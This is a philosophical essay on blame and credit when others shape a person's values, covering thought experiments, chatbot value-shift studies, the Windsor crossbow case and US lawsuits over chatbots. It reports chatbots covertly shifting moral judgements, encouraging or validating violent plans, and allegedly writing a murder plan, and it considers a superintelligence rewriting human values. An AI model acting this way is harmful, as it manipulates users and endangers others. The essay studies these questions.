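Diana's credit depends on why she did it. Blomberg's argument that Stringer was fully to blame for the killing also applies to credit, if we replace ill will with concern for the child. On that reasoning, if Diana acted out of such concern, she gets full credit for the rescue alongside Ernie. If she saved the child only to win a bet with another goddess, she deserves little or none, but Ernie's credit stays the same.

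Now suppose that Ernie saves the child and drowns, as Diana knew he would. She may still deserve credit for the child's life, but she also created Ernie in order to sacrifice him. If that wrongs Ernie, the good he did doesn't cancel the wrong.

Diana may also praise Ernie. Capes argued that she could not honestly condemn a murder she wanted and arranged. But she can honestly applaud a rescue she wanted and arranged, even though her applause is partly for herself. Likewise, a God who determines everything could sincerely crown Paul's merits as his own gifts, but on Capes's account he could not sincerely condemn Judas. This justifies treating good and bad deeds differently by keeping God's right to reward people and giving up his right to punish them, which few of the theologians who wanted an asymmetry would accept.

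### The well-raised daughter

A father teaches his daughter to be honest. He explains why lying hurts people, admits his own mistakes, and lets her argue with him. At twenty-five she finds a wallet full of cash and takes it back to its owner. People praise her for returning it and her father for bringing her up well, and nobody thinks his credit reduces hers.

They would be less comfortable if he had used the methods of the thief's mother, correcting every doubt and keeping his daughter away from anyone who disagreed with him. She might return the wallet just the same, but she would have had less chance to make honesty her own. The ordinary father gives his daughter reasons she can use against him. If she later catches him cheating on his taxes, she can tell him in his own words why it is wrong. Diana's Ernie can also reflect on his values, but Diana has already settled what he will conclude.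 Praise for an ordinary upbringing therefore only partly supports praising Ernie.

Another difficulty applies even to good parents. If people deserve less blame when doing right is hard for them, as Montminy and Tinney thought, the daughter should get less credit for returning the wallet than the thief would, since honesty comes easily to her. That seems right about the single act, because walking back to the shop with someone else's money would take the thief more effort. But most people would say the daughter has the better character. A shaper who makes goodness easy may therefore make a person more admirable, even though the person deserves less credit for each good act.

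### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine*, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) imagine a hugely powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit murder or some other gravely wrong act. It then alters his intention, and he thinks that he changed his own mind. It ignores small lies and minor cheating. Savulescu and Persson argue that people would still be free to act morally, because the machine never interferes with anyone who chooses to do so.

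This resembles a kind of thought experiment named after Harry Frankfurt. As De Marco and Cyr describe it, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man called Frank and will make him choose a certain way if he isn't going to do so on his own. Frank makes that choice on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers think Frank is responsible, because he would have chosen the same way if nobody had been watching.

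If they are right, anyone whose decision the machine leaves alone keeps the credit for it. Suppose Anna's business partner has ruined her. She thinks of killing him, sees that it would be monstrous, and drops the idea. The machine played no part, so she gets the credit for her restraint. Ben, in the same position, decides to kill his partner, and the machine removes the intention. He deserves no credit for sparing his partner, and arguably still deserves blame for his decision. Any credit for saving the partner's life goes to whoever built the machine. The machine also leaves everyday decisions alone, so people keep the credit for ordinary kindness and for not telling small lies they could have got away with.

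Anna and Ben both remember being tempted and then thinking better of it, so neither can tell whether the restraint was real. Anna has earned her credit, but she cannot be sure of it. People who know about the machine would have reason to doubt that they, or anyone else, had really chosen to hold back from something terrible. Someone who knows about it might also give up a murder only because the attempt would be pointless, and he would deserve no credit for that either.

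The bioethicist John Harris objects to this kind of moral enhancement because he sees no virtue in doing what you must, and he values the freedom to do wrong. That is a good reason to regret what happens to Ben, since the machine takes away his freedom. The objection is weaker in Anna's case if Wolf or Frankfurt is right, because she did the right thing for her own reasons.

The God Machine also raises a problem for a common defence of God. In Swenson's example, God leaves Chidi's rescue to Eleanor so that she can be responsible for it. But God could wait and step in only if she is about to walk away. Eleanor would still get the credit if she saved Chidi, and he would live even if she didn't. A defender can reply that Chidi's life would then never really have depended on her. That is a real loss, but it isn't obvious that avoiding it justifies letting Chidi die.

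### When good machines crowd out good people

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, give a reason to look beyond single acts. In their mathematical model, people meet at random and play a game where each can cooperate or defect. With their illustrative numbers, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Selfish players care only about points. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Nobody can see anyone else's type.

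Without AI, such a person gains 1 point of value by cooperating if the other side cooperates and loses 1 if it doesn't. She will therefore cooperate only if at least half the population is like her. If only 30 per cent are, everyone defects and both types earn the same, so her type's share of the population does not decline.

Ao and Wu then let each player act through an AI that the other side can see. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves the choice to its user. Suppose nobody is cooperating yet and one conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI. She gains 5 points of value whenever she meets another conditional cooperator, who now cooperates too, and loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish player, who exploits her. So the moral AI is worth adopting if more than a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators. In general, the cutoff is (P − S)/(R + b − S),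 where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, S the payoff for being exploited, and b the extra satisfaction.

At 30 per cent, about 53 per cent of conditional cooperators choose the moral AI under the formula, and some real cooperation begins. But selfish players now average about 1.64 points and conditional cooperators only about 1.10, not counting their satisfaction. In the model, the type that earns more becomes gradually more common. The AI therefore produces good behaviour for a while, but the share of conditional cooperators, the people who care about behaving well, falls towards a sixth. At that point nobody wants the moral AI and everyone defects again.

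This happens without altering anyone's values, and it depends on selfish people remaining free to exploit the rest. The result therefore does not apply to the God Machine, which would restrain everyone. Ao and Wu also found that letting people refuse to deal with others can stop the decline. In one outcome, everybody uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, so both types earn 3. In other outcomes, selfish players still do better, and the model does not determine which outcome a society would reach. The numbers also do not come from any real population.

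When everybody uses the moral AI, everyone behaves equally well, but they don't all deserve equal credit. A conditional cooperator who commits herself to using it because she wants to deal fairly deserves credit for that, like someone who signs a contract to make sure she keeps her word. A selfish player who adopts the same AI because nobody will trade with him otherwise deserves little credit. The AI's designer may deserve credit for the good behavior of both, but has made neither of them a better person.

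### Do people praise as they blame?

*Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directly. Students at the University of Konstanz formed groups of five voters and five recipients. The voters chose between two ways of sharing 50 points, voting one after another and knowing the earlier votes. In one pair of options, either everyone got 5 points or the voters got 9 each and the recipients 1 each. An option needed three votes to win. One recipient could then give up an extra point to reward or punish the voters by up to seven points each. Points used on one voter did not reduce those available for another, so recipients did not have to divide a fixed amount of credit.

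Of the 90 recipients, a third could only punish, a third could only reward, and a third could do both. They rewarded good outcomes much as they punished bad ones. They gave more points to voters who had chosen the outcome while it was still undecided, and the most to the one whose vote decided it. The first person to vote for the outcome got nothing extra. Some recipients hardly rewarded or punished anyone, others concentrated on the deciding voter, and others went by how each person had voted. A small group punished the person who began the chain, but there was no matching group among those who could only reward.

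We can learn more from this experiment about Ernie than about Diana. His decision to jump settled whether the child lived, and people seem to care about that as much for good outcomes as for bad ones. But an early voter doesn't shape anyone the way Diana shaped Ernie. The others remain as free and as selfish as they were before she voted. So the results don't show that people would give Ernie the credit and overlook Diana.

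AI may upset this balance when it does some of the work. In *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry*, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue that people who write with AI may deserve full blame for a harmful text but cannot claim full credit for a good one. Credit usually requires skill or effort, while carelessness is enough for blame. For *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content*, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text if the AI had been trained on the user's own earlier writing. The type of AI made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. This fits the claim that credit depends more than blame on how much the person contributed.

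In these cases the AI produces the text but doesn't change the user. If a man has a chatbot write a letter to a grieving friend, he deserves less credit for the letter than if he had written it himself. If months of conversation with a chatbot have taught him to notice when his friends are grieving, and he then writes the letter himself, he is much more like the well-raised daughter.

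## Do AI developers answer for what people do after a system has changed their values?

If a chatbot can make a man more considerate of his friends, it might also lead him to despise them. If he then cheats one of them, the company that made the chatbot may be in much the same position as the thief's mother. That depends on whether chatbots change what people value, and the evidence that they do is still thin.

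### How much do chatbots change values?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short conversation can shift moral judgements. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a more lenient view of any act they had rated above 5 and a stricter view of any they had rated below 5. Participants also discussed four other acts with a second chatbot that stayed off moral questions. Everyone rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 rated them a third time about two weeks later.

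| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral questions | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings rose by more than a point when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by about half a point when it argued for leniency, and both changes lasted. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that nobody noticed the attempt to influence them, but people can notice that someone is arguing a case and still like him.

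Another weakness of the design is that people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. This chatbot always argued towards the middle, so ratings might have moved that way without its arguments. The averages for the second chatbot would not show such a drift, because they mix high ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out, but a larger study in which the chatbot argued in a random direction would be more convincing.

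The experiment also measured how participants rated acts, not how they behaved. Even their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently. Someone who now rates favouritism 6.8 instead of 7.5 may have heard a good argument for leniency, and may still treat her own relatives as she did before.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They define values as guiding principles that hold across many situations, so a changed rating of one act would hardly count. They call a value judgement distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals those values, they looked for the *potential* for distortion,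 which arises when a user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. In the severe form, a user does this systematically and might say that she trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

Anthropic estimates that the severe form occurs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and a mild form in about 1 in 70. At a hundred million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 would be severe. In one typical pattern, users kept asking whether a partner was manipulating them or whether they themselves were in the wrong. The chatbot called the partner "toxic" or told the user to leave, and the user accepted this.

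In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which a value judgement had actually become distorted. But their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person who had fully adopted a new value would not regret the change, so the method would miss the people who had changed most.

Users regretted some of the messages they had let Claude write to partners and relatives. "It wasn't me," some wrote, or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Such cases made up about 1 in 5,500 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values.

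The two studies show that a chatbot can shift people's moral ratings for two weeks when instructed to, and that a small proportion of users ask a chatbot to judge for them. Neither shows a chatbot giving someone new values that then led them to do wrong.

### What the company wanted and what it knew

Suppose a year of talking to a chatbot changes Rosa's values so that she no longer minds hurting her relatives for money, and she talks her aunt into buying a worthless investment. The share of the blame that falls on the chatbot's developer depends on what the developer wanted, what it knew, and what Rosa had asked for.

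The company might have intended both the change in Rosa's values and the fraud. Perhaps it earns a commission on the investment and built the chatbot to wear down people's reluctance to cheat their families. The company would then be like Stringer, who told Omar the truth in order to get Mouzone killed. On Blomberg's argument, the company is fully to blame for the fraud, alongside Rosa, and it has also wronged Rosa by corrupting her. But a company can intend to change people's values without intending any crime. If its founder thinks family loyalty is old-fashioned and secretly trains users out of it, he wrongs Rosa, though his share of the blame for the fraud depends on whether he could have foreseen it.

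A different company doesn't want such a change, but its own tests show that its chatbot makes some people callous by always taking the user's side. It keeps the chatbot anyway because users like it. The company foresees the harm without intending it, so it needs a serious reason for allowing it, and popularity isn't one. It would have a much better defence if the chatbot helped a great many people and the company had already done what it reasonably could to prevent the harm. Car makers know that some drivers will use their cars to commit crimes, but few people think the car makers share the guilt.

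A company could drift into this position if, as the approval ratings suggest, people like conversations in which they give up their own judgement. Training its chatbot to please them may then produce more such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on a set of difficult prompts it neither encouraged nor discouraged answers that took over the user's judgement. The prompts were artificial, so this does not show what happens in ordinary training, but it suggests that a developer who wants to prevent the problem has to target it directly.

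A negligent company that never ran the tests did not foresee that Rosa would change, so Blomberg's argument doesn't apply to it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can be to blame for a danger they never thought of. One answer is to trace the blame back to an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver who could not steer but could have stayed sober. If managers decided not to look for effects on users for fear of what they might find, they are to blame for their ignorance and for at least part of its results. If nobody thought of the danger, much depends on whether they should have. Not having thought of it was a more plausible excuse in 2021 than it is now that a leading developer has published figures.

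Finally, Rosa might have asked for the change. Suppose she told the chatbot that she wanted to stop feeling guilty whenever she spent money on herself. Bypassing theorists usually make an exception for people who arranged or agreed to the change, so Rosa could not say that someone had tampered with her. She would be more like Chuck, who set out to get rid of his own misgivings. The company would have done her little or no wrong, and it would bear little blame for the fraud if that came as a surprise.

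However, Rosa can consent only to changes in herself, not to her aunt being cheated. If she had said she wanted to stop feeling guilty *so that* she could cheat her aunt, a company that knowingly let its chatbot help would be close to an accomplice. Most of the users in Anthropic's data also didn't ask for new values. They asked whether they were in the wrong, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let the answer change what they care about.

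Rosa may be equally to blame whichever company made the chatbot. If the chatbot gave her arguments that she could weigh and reject, she is as responsible as someone who took the same ideas from a book. If it bypassed her judgement, she is less to blame, even if the company meant no harm. Only philosophers who focus on the manipulator would excuse her further because the company had planned her crime.

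### What the European Union forbids

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has forbidden companies to sell or use an AI system that works on people subliminally, or by purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of the following are true:

- The aim *or the effect* is to distort a person's behaviour materially.
- The system does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
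- The person makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour, with similar harm, by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

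The words "or the effect" matter for Rosa's case because, according to the Act's preamble, a company can break the rule without intending harm. The ban could therefore cover a company that only foresaw the harm or carelessly missed it. Harm to others also counts, which would include the aunt. But the technique must be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and it is doubtful whether always agreeing with the user qualifies.

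The Act also protects people's decisions, not their values. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment hid its purpose and changed people's moral ratings, but as far as anyone knows it led nobody to make a harmful decision. A product that made millions of people slightly more callous might also escape the ban, because it would be hard to connect the change to any particular decision.

### The crossbow at Windsor

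An English court has examined a chatbot's part in a planned killing. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion named Sarai on the app Replika, and the two had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Three days before Christmas he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

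Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the Sovereign. The judge in *R v Chail* found that Chail had conceived the plan early in 2021 (Hilliard, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). Chail bought the crossbow in November and joined Replika only on 2 December, so Sarai cannot have given him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai seemed to give him. Another, who did not think Chail was psychotic, said Sarai's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

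Hilliard decided that Chail was psychotic by the time he reached the castle. One of Chail's delusions was that he was communicating with an angel through the app. The judge shortened the sentence because of Chail's mental disorder, but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. He called Chail's responsibility "still significant", partly because Chail had formed the plan before he became ill. He sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital.

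This fits the principle that a person's blame depends on his own state and conduct, not on who else was involved. It also gives weight to how Chail came to have his purpose, as bypassing theorists do, since he had already adopted it while he was well. Replika's maker was not on trial. If the company bears any blame, it is for strengthening a purpose Chail already had, not for giving him new values. Hilliard did not suggest that the company wanted an assassination or knew one was coming.

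Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realised he was not a killer, and gave himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. A companion program built to be supportive may therefore have both encouraged the crime and helped to stop it. There is no sign that the company intended either result, so it deserves little credit for helping to stop the crime, but it could still be to blame for the encouragement if it was careless.

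### The American suits

Several lawsuits in the United States go further and allege that a chatbot helped cause an attack. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate says OpenAI's ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His mother's estate had already sued OpenAI in California state court. That suit also accuses Microsoft, a part-owner of OpenAI, of approving an unsafe version of the chatbot, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son*.

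The two suits separate wrongs like those Stringer did to Mouzone and to Omar. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the mother's case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, while the son's, in federal court, is about whether it contributed to his suicide. Soelberg is the killer in the first case and a victim in the second, and he could be both. On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal case while the state case went ahead. Courthouse News reports that he saw "substantial doubt" that deciding one would decide the other. The mother's case is one of twelve that a San Francisco judge grouped together in February 2026 and put on hold until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Neither order decides whether ChatGPT helped to cause the killing.

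If the allegations are true, ChatGPT mainly affected what Soelberg believed. A man who comes to think that his mother is a spy may care about the same things as before, and his excuse would be delusion rather than corrupted values. The newest suit of this kind, from about November 2026, also mainly concerns beliefs. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, it alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him. These cases resemble the version of Stringer's story in which he deceives Omar with forged evidence, except that Stringer knew the evidence was false and wanted a death.

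Several suits concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a student, Phoenix Ikner, killed two people. According to state authorities, ChatGPT gave Ikner information about when and where he would find the most victims and what gun and ammunition to use (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). This is help with the means, like the driving instructor's, though an instructor who could tell what the lessons were for would have no excuse. But CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* reports that records of his prompts indicate he also used ChatGPT to validate or justify his violent thoughts. If its answers made him more willing to kill, they affected his values.

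One of these suits, Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting. It opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. ChatGPT is not a person, so the case has to rest on what people at OpenAI did or failed to do. The company denies wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that it has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

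Courts had already heard similar defences in a case about a teenager's suicide. In a filing quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech, that the chatbot was a service and not a product, and that the company had no relevant legal duty. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed anyway, including one for wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether anyone was liable, and the boy had harmed himself, not someone else.

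Where the user harms another person, the company can also argue that a free adult's crime breaks the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects the negligence claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case. It also doubts whether courts will subject this kind of software to strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. A company could therefore be legally liable without being morally to blame, or the reverse. As of early December 2026, there was no reported verdict in any of these suits over harm to others.

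### What developers can say for themselves

Developers can point out that users make their own choices. Anthropic stresses that the people in its data were not passive victims of manipulation. They asked for verdicts and scripts, seldom objected, and gave up their judgement voluntarily, with "Claude obliging rather than redirecting." This is a fair answer to the charge that the chatbot pushed them, but it does not clear the company, which can be to blame as well as Rosa. The company also decides how readily its chatbot obliges, and we would not excuse a doctor for prescribing whatever her patients wanted just because they had asked for it.

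Another defence is that nobody can build a chatbot that leaves people as they were. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research from psychology and economics suggesting that people form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others. On their view, any system that structures these activities will influence what people want. Rosa's chatbot would also have affected her if it had scolded her or refused to discuss her family. Kanwal and Tran do not treat this as an excuse, and conclude that developers should take charge of the influence and keep it within limits, one of which is that people would endorse the change on reflection. Parents cannot avoid shaping their children either, but nobody thinks this excuses the thief's mother, who could have taught him something else.

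It is harder to say what a careful developer should choose. Sharma and colleagues want a chatbot to help people discover their own values, and they warn that replacing those values is disempowering even when the developer means well. That would be good advice for most conversations about a difficult partner, but not for one with Rosa once she is looking for ways to cheat her aunt, since helping her act on her values would then help her commit fraud. Sharma and colleagues left conversations with malicious users out of their analysis, and they say a model should not help such people achieve their aims. But the developer then has to decide which values are bad enough to resist, and becomes partly answerable for that decision too.

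A developer's strongest defence is that it did not know what a particular user would do. The thief's mother knew her son, but a company with millions of users has never heard of Rosa. Suppose that ten million people use a chatbot, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a serious crime because of how it changed them. Rosa will almost certainly not commit one, but the company should expect about ten such crimes, and the chance of none is only about 1 in 22,000. The company decided to release the chatbot to everyone, not to Rosa in particular, so it should answer for what it could foresee from that decision. Nobody yet knows the real rate, however, and it may be far lower.

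Sometimes a company does learn about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, recently out of a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to hand over his chat logs. If the lawyer is right about the dates, OpenAI cannot say it had no idea during those months who might be in danger.

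## What would a superintelligence own if it reshaped human values?

A chatbot company can usually say in its defense that it did not know what any particular user would do. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might not have that excuse. If it could predict how a change in someone's values would affect their conduct, and could make that change, it would be more like Hume's Creator than like the company. Few writers have asked directly who would be to blame for what people did after their values were changed this way, so most of the answer has to come from arguments about gods, gangsters and neuroscientists, some of which may not apply to a machine. Suppose first that the system can foresee, intend and choose much as a person can.

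### What decides the system's share

The system's blame depends mostly on what it intended and foresaw. On Blomberg's argument about Stringer and Omar, a shaper who intends a wrong and correctly foresees that it will probably follow is fully to blame for it, even if he isn't certain. A machine might never be certain. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws of nature like ours. A real system could therefore know much less than the goddess Diana and still foresee enough to be blameworthy.

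The system's control affects how long it stays involved. The thief's mother lost most of her control when her son left home. A system that watched people every day and could correct them at any time would never lose control in this way, so it would be making a new decision each day it left a dangerous change in place.

Whether the change works through a person's reasoning or bypasses it matters more for that person's blame than for the system's. Stringer used only the truth, and Blomberg still holds him fully to blame. Bypassing someone's reasoning also wrongs that person, whatever they do next. If people can examine their new values and give them up, what they do years later is more their own than what they do right after the change.

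Applied to four things a superintelligence might do, these considerations give roughly the following results.

| What the system does | Does it bypass judgement? | Can people revise the result? | Are they to blame for a later wrong? | What the system answers for, if it foresaw the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs people before birth | No, since they have no judgement yet | Yes, unless the design prevents it | Yes, unless being designed is an excuse | The wrong, unless it had a good enough reason |
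| Rewrites adults overnight | Yes | Perhaps, but they start from the new values | Largely excused at first | The wrong, and what it did to them |
| Persuades people all their lives with good arguments | Not if it gives them both sides | Yes | Yes | The wrong, if it intended it or had no serious reason to allow it |
| Leaves values alone | No | It has changed nothing | Yes | At most, failing to prevent the wrong |

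### Designing people before birth

The writer C. S. Lewis imagined something like the first case in the 1940s. In *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out and criticises Lewis's argument. Lewis supposed that one generation would gain enough control over heredity, education and propaganda to decide the values of everyone born later. He called the few people who would make that decision the conditioners. Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but in Lewis's view they were handing on a morality they thought bound them too, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would recognise no such morality. Lewis compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for their own purposes, and he concluded that later generations would be slaves.

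Carlsmith thinks that AI could put some people now alive in the conditioners' position, but he denies that everyone they created would be a slave. He imagines having to create either Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will receive a machine that can produce either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will use it to produce joy, and Bob does. Nobody threatens Bob, and he can deliberate as long as he likes. Carlsmith concludes, "You both chose, both freely." He rejects the idea of a limited budget of freedom, much as Kaiserman rejects the idea of a fixed pie of blame.

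If Carlsmith's Bob is free when he produces joy, he should also be free if a superintelligence designs him knowing that he will beat up a neighbour at thirty. Together with Blomberg's argument, this implies that Bob and the superintelligence can both be fully to blame for the beating. Carlsmith does not draw that conclusion, and anyone who thinks Ernie is not to blame for what Diana designed him to do will reject it.

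Fischer's views give some support to treating this case differently from the next one. He is inclined to hold Ernie responsible, but according to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he excuses Professor Plum when neuroscientists interfere directly with Plum's reasoning just before Plum acts, because the process that leads to the decision is then not Plum's own.

One reader told Carlsmith that Bob would be freer if he could understand that someone had given him his values, and could then reject them. A system that designed Bob without this ability would have a weaker claim that his later conduct was his own. Carlsmith also grants that the power to create people can be tyrannical even when they are glad to exist. His example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

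### Rewriting adults overnight

Creating Bob instead of Alice differs from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Carlsmith points out that Alice already has values and does not want anyone to change them. He thinks forcing new values on people would be wrong even if they were objectively correct values, and he remarks that Christians need not endorse inquisitions.

But Carlsmith allows an exception. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and your only weapon is a dart containing a drug that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith says you may shoot. If it would be permissible to kill the man to save the children, it is hard to see why changing him would be worse. The exception depends on what the man is about to do, not on his having different values from yours, so it would not permit you to shoot the dart at a law-abiding woman who likes to stack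 paperclips in her garden. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might be justified in changing the values of a man who was about to kill, but not in changing the values of a whole city because it contained a few such men.

The system might argue that people would have agreed to the change if they had understood it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to doubt this argument in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* To show how hard it would be to direct a superintelligence, he writes seven imaginary memoirs by humans who exist to serve ants. In the last one, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they knew what humans know, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want in such matters, because ants that understood physics would be a different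 kind of creature. Similarly, there may be no fact about what Alice would have agreed to if she would have had to become a different kind of person to understand the question.

### Persuading people all their lives

Carlsmith is happy for others to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He cares whether people agree to the conversation, understand what it involves and can leave. He also warns that outside influences partly form people's values. A small child has few settled values for a teacher to consult, and argument, friendship and art help make even adults who they are. A persuader therefore cannot always claim to have only helped someone see what they already believed.

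Suppose a superintelligence talks with a man called Owen for forty years. It never lies to him and gives him only good arguments, but it knows which ones will move him, and in what order. At sixty he becomes convinced that he ought to burn down a laboratory that tests drugs on animals, and he does so. Owen is to blame, as he would be if he had got his ideas from books. If the system wanted the fire, it is in Stringer's position and is fully to blame as well.

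The system may have left Owen's judgement less free than the quality of its arguments suggests. The reader who wrote about Bob also contrasted making art, a "fair fight" in which other artists can answer, with locking someone in a room with propaganda tapes. Owen heard one side for forty years from a speaker he could never out-argue, so he did not get a fair fight either. The system could have made it fairer by giving him the best case against burning the laboratory. If he had still burned it down, the system would have a better claim that the decision was his.

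### Leaving values alone

A superintelligence might decide not to change anyone. Carlsmith agrees that this is a good way to avoid being a tyrant, but he does not think it is always the best choice. Not intervening leaves people's values to other agents and to blind natural processes, and nature produced smallpox as well as human kindness. If knowingly allowing a wrong is no better than causing it, then leaving Owen unchanged and watching him burn the laboratory would be no better than causing him to burn it.

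But it could instead warn the laboratory or lock the doors without touching Owen's values, so respect for his values does not justify letting the fire happen. Preventing acts carries its own risk. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold worry that machines with higher moral standards than ours might restrict us so skilfully that we wouldn't notice we were living in a "well-curated moral zoo". They also point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. Losing the freedom to burn down a laboratory seems closer to that kind of progress than to life in a zoo.

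Responsibility also depends on who decided that the system should hold back. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can steer an ant infected with a fungus away from its colony, but they may not treat the fungus with medicine, and many colonies die. If people forbade a superintelligence to alter anyone's values, they would bear some responsibility for the wrongs it could otherwise have prevented. The superintelligence could not use their orders as an excuse if it chose that policy itself.

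### Is the machine an agent at all?

So far we have assumed that the machine has intentions and reasons, as a person does. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that even a machine that seemed to have them would normally not be responsible for what it did. He begins with three conditions for responsibility: controlling one's action, intending it, and knowing what will follow and whether it is harmful. We hold companies responsible although they are not conscious, and he thinks a suitable machine could appear to meet the conditions in the same way, even if it were not conscious.

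Courtenage thinks the machine fails the first condition because its designers build it so that its beliefs and desires will lead it to pursue their goal. He compares it to a person under what the philosopher Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control. Such a person does what he wants, but someone else has secretly arranged his wants so that he will do what the controller wishes. We would excuse him, so Courtenage thinks we should excuse the machine. Companies are different because their members have wills of their own and can change the company's aims.

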